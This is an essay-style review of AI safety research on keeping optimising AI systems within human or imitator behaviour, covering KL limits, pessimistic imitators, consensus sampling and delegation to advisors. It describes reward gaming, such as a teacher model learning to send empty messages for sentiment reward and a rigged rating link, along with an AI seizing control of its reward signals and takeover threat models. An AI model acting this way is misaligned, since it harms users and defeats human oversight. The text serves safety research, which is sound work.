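Dai and colleagues also tested KL penalties of several strengths, and over-optimisation set in at smaller KL distances from the starting model than those at which BSPO was still improving. They argue that a KL limit keeps the model close to the starting policy, while the region where the reward model is reliable has a different shape. Because the published version of BSPO also keeps a KL penalty in its reward, the results show that adding a support constraint to a KL penalty helps, but not that the constraint can replace the penalty.

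In these experiments, β describes the reward model's training data rather than a human demonstrator. Most of that data came from UltraFeedback, a collection in which language models wrote nearly all the responses, and the gold model relabelled the preferences. BSPO therefore kept the policy close to what earlier chatbots had written. That suits its purpose of keeping the reward model scoring responses like those it was trained on, but the results are not evidence about confining an AI to human behaviour.

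To get safety as well, one could train a second estimate on trusted people's writing and require each token to pass both tests. The tests can disagree, since a response might read like human writing but be unlike the reward model's training data, or the reverse.

### Masking, and training with no reference

BSPO discourages unsupported tokens without forbidding them. The number per response stayed low in its experiments but didn't reach zero. Hard masking gives a stricter guarantee. At each step, the system sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and renormalises, meaning that it divides the remaining probabilities by their total:

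π_masked(a|s) = π(a|s) · [1 if a is allowed, otherwise 0] / (total π of the allowed tokens).

Developers already use formal grammars to restrict which tokens a model may produce next, so that it writes valid computer code or database queries. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong. In its example, a model would have written "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The model takes the most likely permitted word, "real", and ends up writing "real disaster" where "major success" would have fit the meaning.

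Renormalising after masking hides how unlikely the resulting text would be without the mask. Suppose the only permitted token at each of five successive steps has a probability of 0.001. The model would write that sequence once in 10^15 attempts, but after masking its probability is 1. Tuccio and colleagues avoid this problem in training by generating texts with the mask on but scoring them with the model's unmasked probabilities. Their method improved results by 9.8 points on average over always choosing the most likely permitted token.

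Masking also distorts the choice between permitted beginnings. Suppose a model starts 90% of its replies with "The" and 10% with "Your". Without a mask, only 1% of the replies that start with "The" would be valid, compared with 90% of those that start with "Your". If the invalid replies were then discarded, about 9% of the rest would start with "The". With a mask at each step, 90% of replies still start with "The", because the mask permits that token. The mask then forces the model to finish those replies in valid ways that it would rarely have chosen.

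A support mask on an optimised AI would behave similarly. If training has put 99.99% of the probability on a token that the mask forbids, the mask multiplies the probabilities of all the other tokens by 10,000, and the AI's behaviour depends on tiny probabilities that training had little reason to adjust. Keeping the mask on during training avoids most of this, since the policy then earns its rewards with allowed tokens. In some contexts, no token may pass the threshold, and the designer has to decide what happens then.

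Some recent training for mathematical and logical reasoning has no limit of this kind. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the usual objective, reward minus a weighted KL penalty, and sets the weight to zero, as earlier work had done. The algorithm still limits how much each update can change the policy, but it measures the change from the previous version, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) treats leaving the reference's ε-support as an advantage, because good behaviours may lie outside it.

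### Can a system stay inside a language it has only seen examples of?

All these methods estimate support with a trained model, which may be wrong. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what can be achieved from examples alone, with no limit on computing power and no assumptions about probability. A language here is any infinite set of strings, and could be the set of all replies that a demonstrator might send. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string not yet revealed. It succeeds if, after some finite time, every string it produces belongs to the secret language.

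In an older version of the problem, the algorithm had to identify the language. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago that this is impossible for most collections, because examples never rule out a language that is too large. Suppose one candidate contains all polite replies, and another contains all polite replies that don't reveal another customer's details. Every reply by a polite worker who respects privacy belongs to both. An algorithm that starts with the larger language and keeps it until an example contradicts it could go on revealing customers' details forever.

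Generating new members of a language is easier than identifying the language, because the algorithm can restrict itself to a smaller set. Suppose the candidates are all whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four. After seeing 4, 8 and 20, the algorithm can't determine which is correct, but any other multiple of four belongs to all three. If 6 turns up, it switches to the even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend this idea to infinite lists of candidates by moving down a chain of ever smaller languages that fit the examples. They prove that this works for every countable collection, meaning any collection that can be written as a numbered list.

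Outside countable collections, the guarantee can fail. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) describes two families of languages made up of integers. Each language in the first family contains all the integers from some point upwards, plus an arbitrary selection of others. Each language in the second contains all the negative integers, plus an arbitrary selection of others. An algorithm that knows the family can succeed without seeing any examples, by counting upwards for the first or listing negative numbers for the second, but no algorithm can succeed without knowing the family. Pooling demonstrators could cause the same problem if there is a safe strategy for each kind of person but no single strategy that is safe for all of them.

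The guarantee can also reduce breadth, since the algorithm may end up using only a tiny part of the language. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that no algorithm can in general cover the whole language and also eventually stop making mistakes. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the same conflict under every formal definition of breadth that earlier work had proposed. Similarly, a support constraint learned from examples will probably exclude some things the demonstrator would do if it must never allow anything she wouldn't.

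In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) designed an algorithm that always produces at least a fixed positive fraction of the language, measured along a ranked list of its strings. They later raised the fraction to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more in general, because it produces only one string for each one the adversary reveals, so the adversary can always reveal about half of them first.

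But a high overall fraction can hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every sufficiently large region, such as a topic or a style. For some collections of possible languages, no algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes can guarantee any local coverage. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, as they do in the numerical representations that language models use, there may be no single algorithm that does best for every possible language. In that case, the designer has to decide which possible demonstrators matter most.

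Allowing a few mistakes doesn't always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs collections where even unlimited mistakes don't increase it. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) finds that mistakes at a rate that shrinks towards zero help only when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the language. Real logs are similar because they omit most of what the demonstrator would do. The gain comes from occasionally trying strings that may be invalid, which a support constraint is meant to prevent.

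All these guarantees hold only after some unknown time. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) considers languages that contain every string except those on a finite, unknown list. Generation in the limit is easy here, because an algorithm that goes through all possible strings will eventually pass the last exception. But it can't tell when this has happened, and for any fixed algorithm and any number of rounds, some list of exceptions makes every output in those rounds a mistake. If the exceptions are the few replies that would do serious harm, the guarantee doesn't rule out harm to the first million customers.

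The theory assumes that the algorithm sees only examples that belong to the language, never ones that don't. In the privacy example, one clear statement that the worker would never reveal another customer's details would rule out the larger candidate. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* leaves open which kinds of extra information would let an algorithm be both broad and free of mistakes. People can supply some extra information by marking replies they would refuse to send, which creates part of a list of forbidden actions.

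## What goes wrong when a learned imitator stands in for the human?

When closeness is measured by KL divergence, an AI can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the human, while the AI is far from the human. This can happen because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if two towns are each within 5 km of a third, they are at most 10 km apart. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2025) derives the consequences for AI safety.

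Their example uses a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose the helpdesk worker never sends the link that files a five-star rating, the imitator gives that link a probability of 1%, and the AI copies the imitator exactly. The AI is zero nats from the imitator, and the worker is only 0.01 nats from it, but the AI is infinitely far from the worker. Lowering the 1% to a smaller nonzero probability improves the imitator's fit, but the AI remains infinitely far from the worker.

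Training an imitator β̂ to predict the human β only reduces KL(β||β̂), which barely penalises small probabilities on actions the human never takes. An optimiser benefits from finding those actions. If the imitator gives a 1% probability to sending a rigged link, an AI allowed a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats from the imitator could send the link every time.

### What a careful imitator can't rule out

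Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would make these errors. Their ideal imitator is Bayesian and starts with many candidate models of the human, each with a prior weight. After every recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the action. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

Suppose model A is an accurate model of the worker. Model B makes the same predictions until the company installs a new phone system, then predicts the rigged link every time. If B starts with a millionth of A's weight, it still has a millionth of A's weight after a million replies recorded before the installation, because both models predicted those replies equally well.

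The paper's version of this imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which includes every possible prediction program and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists use it as a model of careful and open-minded prediction.

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. It proves that a policy then exists that earns almost the highest possible reward, and whose KL divergence from the imitator, added up over all the AI's remaining actions, is at most

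0.69 · [K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d] nats.

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises x. U is the reward function, v is the reward the policy has to exceed, and p is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and some housekeeping, and 0.69 converts bits to nats. The paper prints a looser factor, but its proof supports 0.69. In the proof that follows, Δ is the sum in brackets.

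1. Take any program among the candidates.
2. Write a longer program that runs the original until E happens, and after that searches for a policy with a reward above v and follows it.
3. The additions take at most Δ bits, so the new program has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of the original.
4. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change that ratio.
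5. The same is true of every candidate, so at least 2^−Δ of the total weight belongs to programs that start optimising when E happens.
6. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimising policy gives it, and the logarithm of the ratio between them never exceeds Δ bits.

Step 6 covers the whole future at once, so the AI incurs the divergence from the imitator only once. If Δ were 30 bits, an imitator acting alone would start optimising about once in a billion tries. An AI allowed to diverge from the imitator by 21 nats in total could do it every time, and after a million more actions its total divergence would still be only 21 nats.

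The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More demonstrations help only by using up simple events, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest first in your second month of life. They also prove that this help comes extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular date is itself a new event, and some very distant dates, such as day 10^100, have very short descriptions.

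The AI doesn't need to start in a new situation. Copying the imitator exactly uses none of its budget, so if its reward doesn't depend on acting soon, it can copy the imitator until something new happens and then use the whole budget.

### How much the theorem assumes

Cohen and colleagues add assumptions that make the theorem alarming, though the theorem itself doesn't concern danger. In their scenario, the AI acts in the real world and its reward is a simple sum of signals it receives, so K(U) is small. The AI could get the maximum reward forever by seizing control of those signals, and no safe strategy does nearly as well. The AI is also capable enough to recognize this. If safe strategies could earn almost as much, a policy with near-maximal reward would not have to be harmful.

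The theorem also assumes that the AI acts in one unbroken sequence. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh with a new budget would have to make the switch again every time, and its budget might never be large enough. A long-running agent fits the theorem better, since even the budget of 0.01 nats per token mentioned earlier would add up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

The largest assumption is Solomonoff induction, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted average over all programs, and real language models do not. They argue that if something goes wrong for an unboundedly careful predictor, it may also go wrong for real predictors as they become more careful. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove anything about existing systems, and the size of d for any real network is unknown.

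A support constraint based on this imitator does no better than a KL limit. Every computable behaviour has some weight in the mixture, so requiring β̂ to be above zero rules out nothing the AI could plan. A threshold on each step does catch an abrupt switch, because an action with a probability of one in a billion falls below any practical ε. But the AI may be able to switch gradually. Suppose the optimising programs predict ten particular actions in a row with certainty, while the programs that model the human accurately give each of them one chance in eight. All ten pass a 1% threshold. The odds in favour of the optimising programs rise by a factor of 8^10, about a billion, which cancels their 30-bit handicap. They now hold about half the weight, so the imitator gives their next action a probability of about 50%, however inhuman it is.

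### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used the base model of Mixtral-8x7B both as the imitator and as a student in a written conversation. The AI in training played the teacher, and was a small network that read Mixtral's activations and adjusted its next-token probabilities. After each student reply, a separate program scored the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

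With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and it uses so few tokens that many fit into one episode. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several blank turns, Mixtral itself is likely to produce another. 10 nats weren't enough for the teacher to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used almost all of them to move towards empty replies.

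GPT-3.5 Turbo judged pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the less optimised teacher. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

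A 10-nat limit lets the AI teacher adopt a behaviour that the imitator shows once in 22,000 (e^10) attempts. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the AI teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the training text. Nobody has counted these conversations, so this is a guess. Web text may include blank templates and badly copied scripts, which would make silent teachers more common in the data than in classrooms.

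They also doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the teacher's budget per token. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence, not the average per token.

The evidence comes from seven training runs, three with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because the teacher had learned to earn much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a strong optimiser does with its budget, but it leaves open how often training finds the exploit. The experiment also tests only part of the theory. The teacher's silence is simple and, as predicted, used little of the budget under the imitator. But the theorem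 relies on behaviour being simple because it is optimal, which is not why silence is simple, and no unprecedented event triggered the silence. The result is still useful in practice because it shows that a limit that sounds strict let an optimiser take over a conversation with behaviour that hardly anyone would show.

### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

Some imitators fail in the opposite way and predict far too narrow a range of actions in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) describes this in control tasks, where the imitator is usually a neural network trained on the expert's demonstrations to predict an average action and a spread around it. Nothing keeps the spread realistic away from the demonstrations, and the paper reports that it shrinks almost to zero, so the network confidently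 predicts a single action where it has no data.

A collapse in the imitator's variance causes trouble because the KL divergence between two bell curves includes the squared distance between their centres divided by twice that variance. Suppose the AI's actions centre on a point 0.5 away from the imitator's, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the imitator's standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is 1.6 nats. If it has collapsed to 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300 nats. The penalty then outweighs the reward and pulls the AI towards an action that no expert demonstrated there and that may be bad. The training signal also grows as one over the variance, which makes learning unstable. Under a density threshold, the allowed set would shrink to a narrow range around the same action.

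Rudner and colleagues argue that the AI needs more freedom away from the data, and that setting a minimum on the spread of the imitator's predicted actions only stops it from vanishing. They replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The AI then learned faster and did much better on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

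Their remedy gives the AI more freedom where the imitator has the least evidence. This is sensible for a simulated hand learning to open a door, because the reward is correct and the AI can learn from failure. When the reward is flawed, the same freedom lets the AI find the undesirable strategies described in Theorem 1. A safe imitator would need to be neither confident nor permissive in unfamiliar situations.

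### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator, which underestimates the probability of an action. It keeps the same candidate models and weights but replaces the weighted average with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to the action. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer picks.

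Here is how that works with three invented models of the helpdesk worker and α at 0.05.

| | Weight | Refund | Ask for invoice | Rigged link | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.09 | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Model C | 0.01 | 0 | 50% | 50% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 68.4% | 29.3% | 2.3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 60% | 20% | 0 | 20% |

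Model C falls short of the cutoff (0.01 is less than 0.05 times 1), so the pessimistic imitator uses only A and B. The ordinary imitator gives the rigged link a probability of 2.3%, and an AI can raise that to 100% with a KL divergence of 3.8 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of the probabilities from A and B, so the rigged link gets zero because A gives it zero. These lower probabilities add up to 80%, and the imitator asks the human what to do the remaining 20% of the time.

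If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. For every action, the ratio of the AI's probability to the imitator's is then at least as large as the ratio of the AI's probability to the human's. So any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the human, which is Theorem 4 of the paper. The imitator also gives zero probability to anything the human would never do, and any action with probability above a threshold ε under the imitator is above it under the human too.

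Cohen and colleagues summarize a limit based on an ordinary Bayesian imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and one based on the pessimistic imitator as "Don't do anything I might never do".

The guarantee depends on α. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model always stays in the plausible set. Suppose model C in the table is the true model, so the worker never gives refunds. With α at 0.05, the plausible set excludes model C, and the imitator wrongly gives refunds 60% of the time. Lowering α to 0.01 brings model C into the set, but the imitator then asks for help 80% of the time.

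An optimiser limited in this way will sometimes have no permitted action, because the plausible models have no action in common. Cohen and colleagues let it decline to act, and suggest giving unfinished sequences a reward of zero so that it acts whenever it can. When it declines, a human would ideally choose the action, so the system needs people on call.

### How often it has to ask

The imitator comes from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), and is designed to keep learning after deployment in a world that never resets. Most theory about imitation assumes that the learner can start again after a mistake. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, presents it as a defence against mesa-optimisers, which are learned models that pursue goals of their own. If one of the plausible models is a mesa-optimiser,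 it can't make the imitator do anything that the other plausible models rule out.

The main result on asking for help is that the expected sum of the cubes of the help probabilities, over infinite time, is finite:

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12),

where θ is the probability of asking at each step, |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true model. The help probability must therefore shrink towards zero, though the total number of requests may still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes would be finite, and the AI would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

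The bound is about 2 × 10^32 for a realistic case with ten actions, a true model whose starting weight w is one in a million, and α set to 10^−8 to give 99% confidence. An AI could ask at every step for 10^32 steps and still satisfy it. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* calls this growth a weakness. It suggests starting with pure demonstrations, which quickly raise the true model's weight if many of the other models make different predictions early on.

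A toy example in the same paper did far better than the bound. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps. At one point the plausible models gave a certain kind of restaurant probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%. But the true model was among the candidates from the start, a condition the paper calls realizability, and nobody can guarantee that condition when the demonstrator is a human.

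The paper also proves that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but this protection is weak because the bound falls only with the cube of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. The bound rules out events that the demonstrator would never cause, but at realistic sizes it is too loose to be useful for an event that she would cause once in a billion lifetimes.

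Cohen and Hutter had already applied pessimism to models of the world, instead of models of a person, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent collects the most probable world-models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor's policy looks better than its own worst case. They proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. They also proved that, with high probability, it is never the first to cause any event in a complexity class chosen in advance, so designers don't need to list the bad events. The 2022 paper applied the worst-case rule to imitation, and the 2025 paper added an optimiser.

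Nobody can yet build the pessimistic imitator for text. It is incomputable if every program is a candidate. Limiting the candidates to programs that run in linear time makes it computable in principle, but it would still have to track an enormous number of programs. Cohen and colleagues say a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important explanation of the data.

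### Attempts since then

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the 2020 agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. When its expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent learns what they can do.

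If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the optimising part of the agent provably never causes event E before a mentor has done so. If E is "an action that every mentor would give probability zero", the agent stays within the mentors' combined support. This is the result the 2025 paper aimed for, and it needs no KL limit. But it does need mentors that short programs can describe, because L doubles with every extra bit of K(E), and no short program describes a person.

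The mentors also have to act often for a long time. Under the schedule in the theorem, random takeovers start with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and last ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the mentors would be acting about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable, that it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and that it might build a successor without the same restrictions.

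*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a run-time check that bounds the probability that an action violates a safety rule, across several plausible hypotheses. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that neural networks can estimate the Bayesian probabilities involved, and notes that such estimates can approach the true values with more computing power alone. But better estimates wouldn't be enough to make an imitator safe, because Theorem 1 applies even to a perfect Bayesian average. The safety has to come from taking the worst case over the hypotheses.

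The closest method that people can run today is consensus sampling, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). It combines several models, of which some unknown ones may be malicious. The method draws an answer from a random model and computes the probability that each model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. After R rejected answers, it gives no answer. If s is 1, the numerator is the lowest probability, as in the pessimistic imitator. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody has to define harm.

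In a small test, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none in 30 prompts. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts with R = 1, but answered all of them with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of bad pictures could still be as high as 12%.

The method has much more difficulty with long texts, because two harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long reply. Their overlap can then shrink exponentially with length, so the method almost always abstains. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short or tightly specified answers. They treat each prompt separately and leave agents that act over many steps to future work. An optimiser on top of the method would have many chances to look for answers on which the models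 wrongly agree.

A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces the number of refusals. One version keeps the rejected answers and, if every round fails, tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected answers that came closest to passing. This would weaken a support constraint, because the system would sometimes release an action that had just failed the test.

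Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give cautious scores. Language models trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic. The method is practical now, and the result suggests that a KL limit partly compensates for overconfident rewards. But the method keeps the AI away from answers that the reward model can't score reliably, which may include perfectly human ones, and it allows inhuman answers whose scores look reliable.

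## Which dangerous strategies does the restriction rule out?

Suppose engineers had a perfect imitator, so that the AI really did stay within the actions people might take. The argument that this would make it safer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some catastrophes can happen only through acts that no human would perform.
2. The restriction stops the AI from performing acts that no human would perform.
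3. So the AI cannot cause those catastrophes.

The argument is valid, but it covers only the catastrophes in the first premise. It leaves out every harm that people already do, including rare misconduct that an AI could make common. The first premise is also hard to establish, because the evidence for it is what humans have done so far, and people would do many things they have never had the chance to do.

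### Why a takeover would be a poor imitation

The strongest published version of this argument is in Cohen and Hutter's November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore differ from humans in two obvious ways, whereas training an imitator pushes it towards being indistinguishable from them.

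Their claim is only about imitation. They think reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible, could plausibly make extinction likely. They want regulators to treat these systems differently from imitators.

If an imitator's distribution over whole courses of action is within 0.001 of the human's in total variation, its chance of taking over is at most 0.001 higher than the human's. A support-constrained AI has no such guarantee, because it optimises a reward and can take a rare human course of action every time.

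Restricting an optimiser to actions a human might take rules out a takeover only if human actions cannot produce one, but history shows just that takeovers are rare. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and none gained total control. If each life were an independent trial, the 3/n bound would put the chance below about 3 in 100 billion per life. That chance would not be worrying in an imitator. But if the outcome depended only on its own choices, an optimiser with a KL budget of about 24 nats could turn a chance of that size into a certainty. The teacher that learned to send empty messages had a budget of 20 nats.

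One of the six counterarguments that Cohen and Hutter answer comes from the AI researcher David Krueger, who suggested that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator might therefore model some human behaviour as the optimal pursuit of X and then pursue X optimally itself, which could mean taking control of everything. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that a model in which people act like people nearly everywhere but plan optimally in a few special contexts is needlessly complicated. They add that no human has ever planned optimally in this sense, not even the engineers who make ever smaller chips.

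The reply works for an imitator acting alone, since a needlessly complicated model gets little weight. But the weight isn't zero, and by Theorem 1 in the later work by Cohen and colleagues, even a tiny weight can be enough for an optimiser to exploit.

### What would people do with power nobody has had?

The main objection is that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could. Many people have sought as much power as they could get, and we don't know what they would have done with the means to get all of it. Cohen and Hutter themselves rely on human inability when they discuss an AI that imitates a novelist. They point out that a human's story about a superintelligence conquering the world will not contain a working plan, because humans can't produce one. If the imitator is safe because of this inability, it stays safe only while it is no more capable than the people it copies.

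The objection is more serious for a support constraint, because support depends on the situation. In principle the demonstrator's support includes what she would do in situations she has never met, but there is no record of anyone in those situations, so nobody can say what the support is and the imitator has to extrapolate. Such situations arise long before anyone is close to ruling the world. A helpdesk AI that talks to ten thousand customers at once is already in one, and nobody knows what the worker it imitates would do if she could read ten thousand complaints at the same moment and act on all of them.

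Defenders can reply that people's appetite for power levels off. Someone who receives ten million dollars will usually invest it and enjoy life rather than gamble it on a bid for world domination. People also tend to gain power gradually, and hardly anyone would choose an extinction that killed their own family. A faithful imitator would share these tendencies, and many imitators would restrain one another.

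This seems right about most people, and a pure imitator would usually act as most people do, although the nearest precedents, the absolute rulers of single countries, include several who killed millions of their own subjects. But an optimiser can choose actions that very few people would take. If one person in a thousand would seize total control given the chance, then seizing it is within the population's support, and an AI whose reward favours it may do it every time. Choosing a single trustworthy demonstrator helps only if she would certainly refuse, and nobody can put her in that position to find out. The objection therefore slightly weakens Cohen and Hutter's claim about imitators, but it greatly weakens any attempt to extend that claim to an AI that optimises within human support.

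The remaining option is for the AI not to extrapolate. In an unfamiliar situation, it can assume that it has no permitted action and ask a person. The pessimistic imitator does this, as does an earlier proposal that includes exact requirements for the person.

### When is human support safe?

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with traps, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can earn. Suppose that in one world, action a always gives a reward of 1, while action b leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no algorithm does well in both. The usual theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after a mistake. Many standard algorithms also explore at random, and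 Kosoy notes that these eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

The proposed solution is an advisor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates, in which case the advisor acts and the agent watches. The advisor has to be "sane", which means two things in every state:

- Every action that she takes with nonzero probability preserves the best reward achievable in the long run. Her support contains no traps.
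- She takes some optimal action with a probability above a fixed minimum, m.

The agent then works as follows.

1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which pairs a model of the world with a model of the advisor.
2. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it currently is, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while.
3. Before each action, it checks that every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a nonzero chance of taking that action. If any hypothesis gives zero, it delegates.
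4. It updates the probabilities as it observes the results, and drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

Step 3 applies a support constraint to the worst case. It resembles the pessimistic imitator but checks only whether the lowest probability is zero.

The result is a bound on regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best possible policy would earn. As a fraction of the maximum reward, regret is at most a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount on later rewards. The number of delegations grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). For an agent that looks 100 million steps ahead, these two powers of 1−γ are 0.01 and 100. So the agent approaches the best policy while asking for help on a tiny share of steps, even if the advisor rarely takes the best action. Copying the advisor or always delegating to her wouldn't achieve that.

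However, the constant is large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and an m of 1%, the bound guarantees a regret below 1% only for an agent that looks about 2.5 × 10^16 steps ahead, even with the most favourable values for everything the theorem leaves open. At one step a second, that is about 800 million years. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a useful figure for a real system.

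The second condition on the advisor is milder than the first. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory required the best action to be the one she was most likely to take. Now she only has to take it sometimes, although the bounds get worse as m shrinks. The condition still fails for a move like AlphaGo's move 37 if no advisor would ever play it.

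The first condition is much more demanding. Surgeons and pilots sometimes make fatal mistakes, so their support contains traps. The agent can't learn this from watching, because every hypothesis on its list assumes a sane advisor. If it sees the advisor make a fatal mistake, it will conclude the action was harmless. A more realistic version might allow an advisor who loses long-run value slowly and cap how far the agent's probabilities can rise above hers, as a quantilizer does. But that would add a density constraint to the support constraint.

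The advisor also has to be sane in every state, including the ones the AI creates. Suppose the helpdesk AI has rebuilt the refund system and then delegates a decision to a worker who has never seen the new version. She may be careful and honest and still make the wrong choice. Unprecedented situations are therefore as much of a problem for the advisor as for the imitator.

The theory also assumes the reward is correct. If the reward is the customer's rating, the best action in the helpdesk example is to send the link that files a five-star rating. An honest worker never sends it, so she fails the second condition and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Delegation addresses irreversible mistakes in an unfamiliar world, but not a flawed proxy reward.

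The more recent *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption that there are finitely many states. Its agent asks a mentor for help when a state is too far from those it knows, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The shortfall is measured against the mentor rather than the best policy, so fatal mistakes that the mentor would also make don't add to it.

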